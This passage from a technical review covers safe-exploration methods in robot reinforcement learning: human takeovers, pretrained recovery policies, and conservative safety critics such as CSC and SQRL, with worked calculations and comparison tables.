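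Work from the company Physical Intelligence, co-authored by Levine, also depends on people. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π∗0.6*, trained a large robot model that made espresso for 13 hours straight. Brewing espresso cannot be reversed, and the researchers list their reliance on people for resets, takeovers and judging success as a limitation. They suggest that a higher-level policy could work out how to reset the scene. Xu, Springenberg and colleagues (2026), in *RL Token*, still relied on people to judge success and take over from the robot, but cut the practice needed to a few hours at most. They also trained the robot to stay close to the movements that a pretrained model suggests, which limits how far it can stray while exploring.

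Supervising a robot takes a lot of human time, and *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes automating the takeovers in HIL-SERL, including those for possible collisions. *ROVE* (2026) points out that operators' corrections to humanoid robots are often hesitant or wrong because the robots are awkward to steer, and that a robot trained to treat these corrections as expert advice may learn the mistakes too.

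### Safety policies trained beforehand

If the reset policy is weakest at the start, when the robot needs it most, an obvious remedy is to train it first. *Learning to explore when mistakes are not allowed* (Pecqueux-Guézénec, Doncieux and Perrin-Gilbert, 2025) trains a safety policy in simulation, where crashes do no damage, and freezes it. A new policy then explores, and the safety policy takes over when danger is near.

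They tested this on a cart balancing a pole and on a drone, both of which fail if they do nothing. An ensemble of critics estimates how many steps the safety policy would need to reach a stable state, averaged over the worst 10% of outcomes. For the cart, the safety policy takes over when this estimate exceeds 70 steps and hands control back when the estimate drops below 30. The safety policy also takes over if the cart is likely to come too close to its limits.

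The cart made at most 27 mistakes in any run of 500,000 steps, and the drone at most 7 in a million, with some runs having none. Because of this caution, the cart reached only about 70% of its goals, compared with 98% for a standard method that ignored safety. Lowering both of the cart's thresholds to 30 eliminated mistakes, but the cart could then reach very few goals.

The number of mistakes depended mostly on the quality of the safety policy. One pretrained policy for the cart led to no mistakes in three runs, and another led to more than 25. Every mistake with the cart happened after the safety policy had taken over, which means the switch came too late. In a typical failure, the critics disagreed strongly beforehand, so Pecqueux-Guézénec and colleagues recommend using disagreement to trigger the switch. Since the exploration was also simulated, the experiments do not show whether such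 a policy would work on a real drone.

*SafeExplorer* (Daneshmand, Khadiv and colleagues, 2026) addresses a problem that arises when two policies control one robot. A recovery policy takes over whenever a walking robot leaves a safe region, defined by the robot's height and tilt and enlarged during training. The walking policy learns with PPO, which makes actions more likely if they turned out better than expected. If PPO treats the recovery policy's actions as the walking policy's own, it updates the walking policy using actions that policy didn't choose.

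SafeExplorer leaves those actions out of the main update. Separately, it trains the walking policy to imitate them, but only when the recovery succeeded. (Leave No Trace avoids this particular problem by using algorithms that can learn from any policy's actions.) The results are averages over ten simulated runs:

| Robot | Falls with PPO | Falls with SafeExplorer | Reduction | Reduction counting the recovery policy's training |
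|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah (two legs) | 3,899 | 15.3 | 255× | 21.3× |
| Ant (four legs) | 37,600 | 866 | 43× | 2.0× |
| Unitree Go1 (four legs) | 17,458 | 830 | 21× | 2.8× |

The last column is the fairer comparison with a method that learns everything from scratch, because training the recovery policy also caused falls. The figures improve if several training runs reuse the same recovery policy. On the Ant, a method that constrained the number of falls had about as few (838) but earned less than half the reward.

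The Ant's recovery policy was also the least reliable, failing in 8.7% of its interventions. Imitating only the successful recoveries let all ten Ant runs reach the target reward, while at most two did without it. A worse recovery policy can do more harm than good. In tests on another simulated walker, Daneshmand and colleagues found that poor recovery policies caused about three times as many falls as PPO alone and kept the robot from learning to walk.

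## Position three: refuse actions that a pessimistic estimate rates as dangerous

Conservative Safety Critics (CSC), a method from Bharadhwaj and colleagues, uses a single policy and a critic that estimates how likely each proposed action is to end in failure. If the estimate is too high, the robot draws another action from the same policy, so it doesn't have to learn a separate recovery policy. Training pushes the critic's estimates upward so that it errs towards false alarms rather than missed dangers.

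The only safety information CSC needs is a flag that is 1 when the robot has failed and 0 otherwise. Nobody has to mark dangerous places in advance, supply a safe controller or measure how close the robot came to failing. A failure ends the episode, so the critic's estimate can be read as the probability of failure.

### A critic that overestimates risk

An ordinary critic learns from recorded actions, so its estimate for an action the robot has never tried in a given state is a guess. If the guess is too low, the filter lets a dangerous action through.

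CSC adapts a remedy from conservative Q-learning, which Aviral Kumar, Levine and two colleagues had published a few months earlier for agents that learn from a fixed set of recordings. Such an agent tends to overrate the reward of untried actions, so conservative Q-learning pushes the reward estimates down. Bharadhwaj and colleagues reverse the sign, because an estimate of failure is cautious when it is too high. With Q_C for the safety critic, the loss that training minimises is

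α × (average Q_C of recorded actions − average Q_C of the current policy's actions) + ½ × average of (Q_C − target)²

The first part shrinks when Q_C rises for actions the current policy would choose and falls for actions in the recordings. The weight α, which was 0.5 in the experiments, sets the strength of this effect. The second part is ordinary critic training, where the target combines the failure flag with the estimate for the next step.

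A simplified case shows the effect. If the critic were a table with a separate entry for each state and action, the entry that minimises the loss would be

Q_C = target + α × (π/β − 1)

where π is how often the current policy picks the action in that state and β is how often the recordings contain it. Suppose a car nearing a wall can swerve or brake. The policy now swerves 60% of the time, but in the recordings the car swerved only 40% of the time. With α at 0.5, the estimate for swerving ends up 0.25 above its target and the estimate for braking 0.17 below. Averaged over the policy's own choices, the critic overestimates the risk by 0.08.

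So the critic is pessimistic on average but not about every action. *Safe Autonomous Racing via Approximate Reachability on Ego-vision* (2021) makes the same point about CSC's training objective. This matters because the filter evaluates each action separately. In the example, the critic rates braking as safer than the data suggest only because the policy has moved away from it.

### From the estimate to the action

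An action passes the filter if Q_C ≤ ε. The threshold changes after each round of data collection:

ε = (1 − γ)(χ − last round's failure rate)

Here χ is the highest acceptable probability of failure per episode, and multiplying by 1 − γ turns the allowance for a whole episode into a much smaller one for a single action. With γ at 0.99, χ at 0.05 and a failure rate of 0.02, ε is 0.01 × 0.03, or 0.0003. If the failure rate is 0.08 instead, ε is −0.0003, and no action passes because a probability cannot be negative.

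The robot draws up to 100 actions from its policy and, if none passes the threshold, takes the one with the lowest estimated danger. Bharadhwaj and colleagues describe two versions of what happens when an action does pass. In the first, the robot takes the first action that passes. In the second, which they say they use in practice, it draws 100 actions and takes the passing action with the lowest estimated danger. Read literally, the second version makes the threshold irrelevant, because the robot takes the action with the lowest estimate of the 100 whether or not it passes.

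The filter can choose only among actions that the policy proposes, so the policy has to become safer too. Each update applies the adjustable penalty from constrained reinforcement learning to predicted failures. The update must also keep the new policy close to the old one, because the failure rate was measured on the old policy and is a poor guide to a policy that behaves very differently. The KL divergence between the two policies, which is 0 when they choose identically and grows as they differ, can be at most δ = 0.01.

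### Testing the guarantee at the published settings

Theorem 1 limits how often the robot can fail after any update. With high probability,

P(failure in an episode) ≤ χ + ζ − Δ/(1 − γ) + √(2δ) · γ · ε_C/(1 − γ)²

The error ζ comes from measuring the failure rate on a limited number of samples. Δ is the critic's average overestimate of how much riskier the new policy's actions are than the old policy's. It lowers the bound because a policy that meets the limit when its risk is overestimated has a true risk somewhat below the limit. The last term covers the harm that changing the policy could do, where ε_C is the largest change in failure risk, over all states, from letting the new policy choose one action. If Δ is large enough to cancel ζ and the last term, the failure probability stays below χ after every update, as safe exploration requires.

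The published settings fall far short of this. Bharadhwaj and colleagues use the bound ε_C ≤ 2. With γ at 0.99 and δ at 0.01, the numerator of the last term is √0.02 × 0.99 × 2, or about 0.28, and dividing by 0.01² gives 2,800. Since Δ/(1 − γ) is 100Δ, Δ would have to exceed 28.

Δ cannot be large enough to make the guarantee work with the values used. It compares an estimated difference between two failure probabilities with the true difference. The critic's estimates are capped at 1, so each difference lies between −1 and 1, and Δ is at most 2. Even with Δ at 2, the theorem only limits the probability of failure to below about 2,600, which is no limit because a probability cannot exceed 1. For the guarantee to work at that Δ, δ would have to be about 0.00005, roughly 200 times smaller than the value used. Reducing ε_C to below about 0.14 would also work, but Δ would still have to be 2,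 which requires the critic to be as wrong as it can be.

Under Theorem 3, if χ shrinks in proportion to 1/√t, where t counts the updates, total failures grow only with the square root of the training steps, so four times as much training roughly doubles the failures. The proof has the same problem, because it drops a term that can be ignored only if Δ exceeds the same threshold of 28. The result also depends on the number of possible states and actions, which is infinite for a robot that moves continuously.

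CSC may still be safe in practice, but the evidence for that has to come from experiments. Bharadhwaj and colleagues concede that the guarantee fails early in training, when the critic is inaccurate and the robot may use all 100 draws without finding an acceptable action. Removing the cap on draws would not help because, as they explain, a critic that greatly overestimates risk would reject every action and the robot would never move. A working robot therefore needs a critic that overestimates risk only modestly, by less than the theorem requires.

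### Five simulated tasks

Two of the tasks were mazes with traps, one for a simple point-shaped agent and one for a car. The agent died after spending 25 steps inside traps. In two other tasks, a robot arm had to push a block across a table, in one without toppling it and in the other without letting it leave a marked area. In the last task, a four-legged robot had to walk without falling. Because this was so hard, every method started from a controller that could already keep the robot standing.

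CSC had clearly fewer failures during training than the comparison methods, and its task rewards were similar or better. Bharadhwaj and colleagues report up to 50% fewer failures than earlier safe exploration methods. Each result is based on four random seeds.

One of the comparison methods adapted the reset critic from Leave No Trace into a safety critic, with an ensemble of 20 networks in place of the pessimistic loss. Both this method and an established method for constrained reinforcement learning eventually had almost no failures, but CSC reached that level much earlier. The comparison is better evidence about how to handle an unreliable critic than about whether filtering is better than resetting.

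Lower values of χ led to fewer failures and slower learning. Even with χ at 0, there were quite a few failures at the start, and it took about 500 episodes for the failure rate to drop below the chosen limits.

It is less clear how much the pessimism itself contributed. Values of 0.05, 0.5 and 5 for α gave nearly the same performance, although the last pushes the estimates 100 times as hard as the first. This makes α easy to choose, but it is odd if the method works because of overestimation. The three values do not include 0, which would have shown how the same algorithm performs with an ordinary critic.

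Prior data helped a lot in the car maze. Bharadhwaj and colleagues gave each method 1,000 recorded steps, labelled by whether the car was in a trap. Every method then failed less often. CSC benefited most, which they suggest is because its loss comes from a technique designed for recorded data. Labelling 1,000 steps is worthwhile if each real failure wrecks a car, but someone has to know where the traps are to do it.

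### Making the mistakes somewhere else first

In *Learning to be Safe*, Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020) extended the use of prior experience. Their method, SQRL, replaces Leave No Trace's reset policy with a safety critic. It appeared at the same time as CSC and filters actions in much the same way, by assigning zero probability to any action whose estimated failure risk is too high.

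The main difference is that SQRL first trains the critic on an easier task where failures are tolerable, for example in simulation or with a slow-moving robot. The robot then uses the critic to reject actions it rates as dangerous while learning the real task. In simulated navigation, four-legged walking and handling objects with a five-fingered hand, Srinivasan and colleagues found substantially fewer falls and drops than with earlier methods, and faster learning on the new tasks.

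SQRL also addresses the risk of overestimating danger, the opposite of the error CSC guards against. Because the early policy was bad, the past data contains many careful actions followed by reckless ones, and a critic trained on all of it may rate the careful actions as dangerous. SQRL avoids this by training the critic only on fresh attempts in which the filter was already active, so that a safe action is usually followed by another safe one. CSC keeps the old data and makes the critic's estimates pessimistic.

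Pre-training lets failures happen where they do less harm, but it works only if the dangers there resemble those the robot faces later. A robot trained on falls on flat ground may predict falls on ice poorly. Still, skipping pre-training seems to make a safety critic less effective, as the safety critic's weak result in the RACER experiments suggests. That baseline followed SQRL rather than the full CSC method, so its result provides little evidence about CSC's pessimistic loss.

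### What other researchers found

Mani, Mai and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning*, ran CSC with its original settings on two simulated navigation tasks for 2 million steps. CSC kept to the safety limit better than a competing method but did worse at the tasks. They attribute such results to the lasting influence of early failures, which lead a heavily penalized agent to overestimate danger and stop exploring. In a small grid world, their standard agent learned to move back and forth between two or three squares near the start, where it avoided the water but rarely reached the goal.

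Their remedy is a second network that predicts a probability distribution over the number of steps to the next unsafe state. The policy receives this prediction as part of its input. This made CSC learn its tasks considerably faster. They give exact figures for other algorithms, including constrained policy optimisation, one of the methods that CSC had been compared with. When a simulated hand learned to turn a pen, the addition cut drops during training from 6,667 to 4,797 and raised the final reward from 4,154 to 7,176. Giving the policy a single failure probability, like the one CSC's critic produces, did not help.

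Bethell, Gerasimou and colleagues (2026), in *Safe But Not Sorry*, tested the pessimistic loss more directly. They compared a plain safety critic, a conservative one and their own version, which concentrates the pessimism where the critic is uncertain and the predicted cost is high. Safety violations add up over an episode in these tasks, so the average cost can exceed 1:

| Task | Cost limit | No critic | Plain critic | Conservative critic | Uncertainty-weighted critic |
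|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CarGoal1 | 1.0 | 1.05 | 1.02 | 1.03 | 0.96 |
| CarGoal2 | 5.0 | 5.36 | 5.65 | 5.28 | 5.05 |
| CarButton1 | 5.0 | 9.50 | 5.96 | 5.57 | 6.01 |
| CarButton2 | 5.0 | 10.30 | 4.04 | 6.49 | 6.32 |
| FetchReach | 5.0 | 8.19 | 3.18 | 3.91 | 3.20 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.1 | 21.82 | 0.32 | 2.71 | 0.20 |

The conservative critic was safer than no critic on all six tasks, but it stayed within the limit on only one. Compared with the plain critic, it had a lower average cost on just two tasks and a higher average reward on four. On CarButton2 it earned a reward of 6.45, against 2.48 for the plain critic, but with more violations. These averages mostly contradict Bethell and colleagues' statement that conservative critics lower costs further than plain ones at the expense of reward. The results vary widely between runs, so the most cautious reading is that uniform pessimism brought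 no consistent gain in safety over the plain critic.

Bethell and colleagues also compared each critic's estimated risk map for CarGoal2 with the true one. The conservative critic was the best at separating safe places from unsafe ones, with an error of 0.04 against 0.09 for the plain critic. But it was the worst at showing how risk changes from one place to the next, with an error of 1.95, against 0.58 for the plain critic and 0.10 for the uncertainty-weighted version. An action filter mainly needs to separate safe from unsafe, while a policy update uses the change in risk to find which direction is safer. The paper describes using the critic for policy updates and mentions no action filter, so it may have tested CSC's pessimism in the role it is least suited to.

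### Changing what the critic estimates

A critic for failure usually discounts the future to keep training stable. At a discount factor of 0.99, a crash certain to happen 100 steps later counts as a failure probability of only 0.37. But a robot with some small chance of failing at every step will eventually fail, so without discounting, every state would be rated as certain to lead to failure.

Jang, Park and colleagues (2025), in *EigenSafe*, avoid both problems by learning how fast the chance of survival decays. For large t, the probability of still being safe after t steps is approximately

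c × ψ(s, a) × λ^t

where c is a constant. The number λ describes the policy as a whole: at 0.999, the chance of survival falls by 0.1% per step. The function ψ rates each action in each state relative to the others, and it can do the work of a safety critic.

Jang and colleagues tested this filter on a real arm that picked up a bowl of almonds and poured them into a pan. The robot drew 50 candidate actions from a policy trained on human demonstrations. Actions rated safer generally did better, but the top-rated action was an exception, and choosing the tenth-safest worked best over 20 trials. They attribute this to the top-rated action being more likely to be an unusual one, for which the critic has little data. CSC's fallback also takes the top-rated action, although its pessimistic loss should lower the ratings of some unfamiliar actions. Jang and colleagues did not compare the two methods,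 and they acknowledge that their critic may overestimate safety early in training, the error CSC was designed to prevent.

Judging one action at a time can also be short-sighted. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues, 2026), the critic rates whole manoeuvres, such as driving to the next intersection, by the probability that every step will be safe. In one simulated town, the car had a 30% chance at each step of repeating its previous move, so braking at the last moment often failed. Rating manoeuvres reduced violations by 75% compared with a filter that checked only the next step, and by 98% when the critic was trained beforehand.

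SQRL and CSC both assume that an unsafe event ends the episode. Ascari and colleagues also object to this assumption in SQRL, since a car that bumps into another can usually drive on. Their alternative requires the designer to provide the manoeuvres and write the rules for what counts as unsafe, whereas CSC needs only the failure flag.
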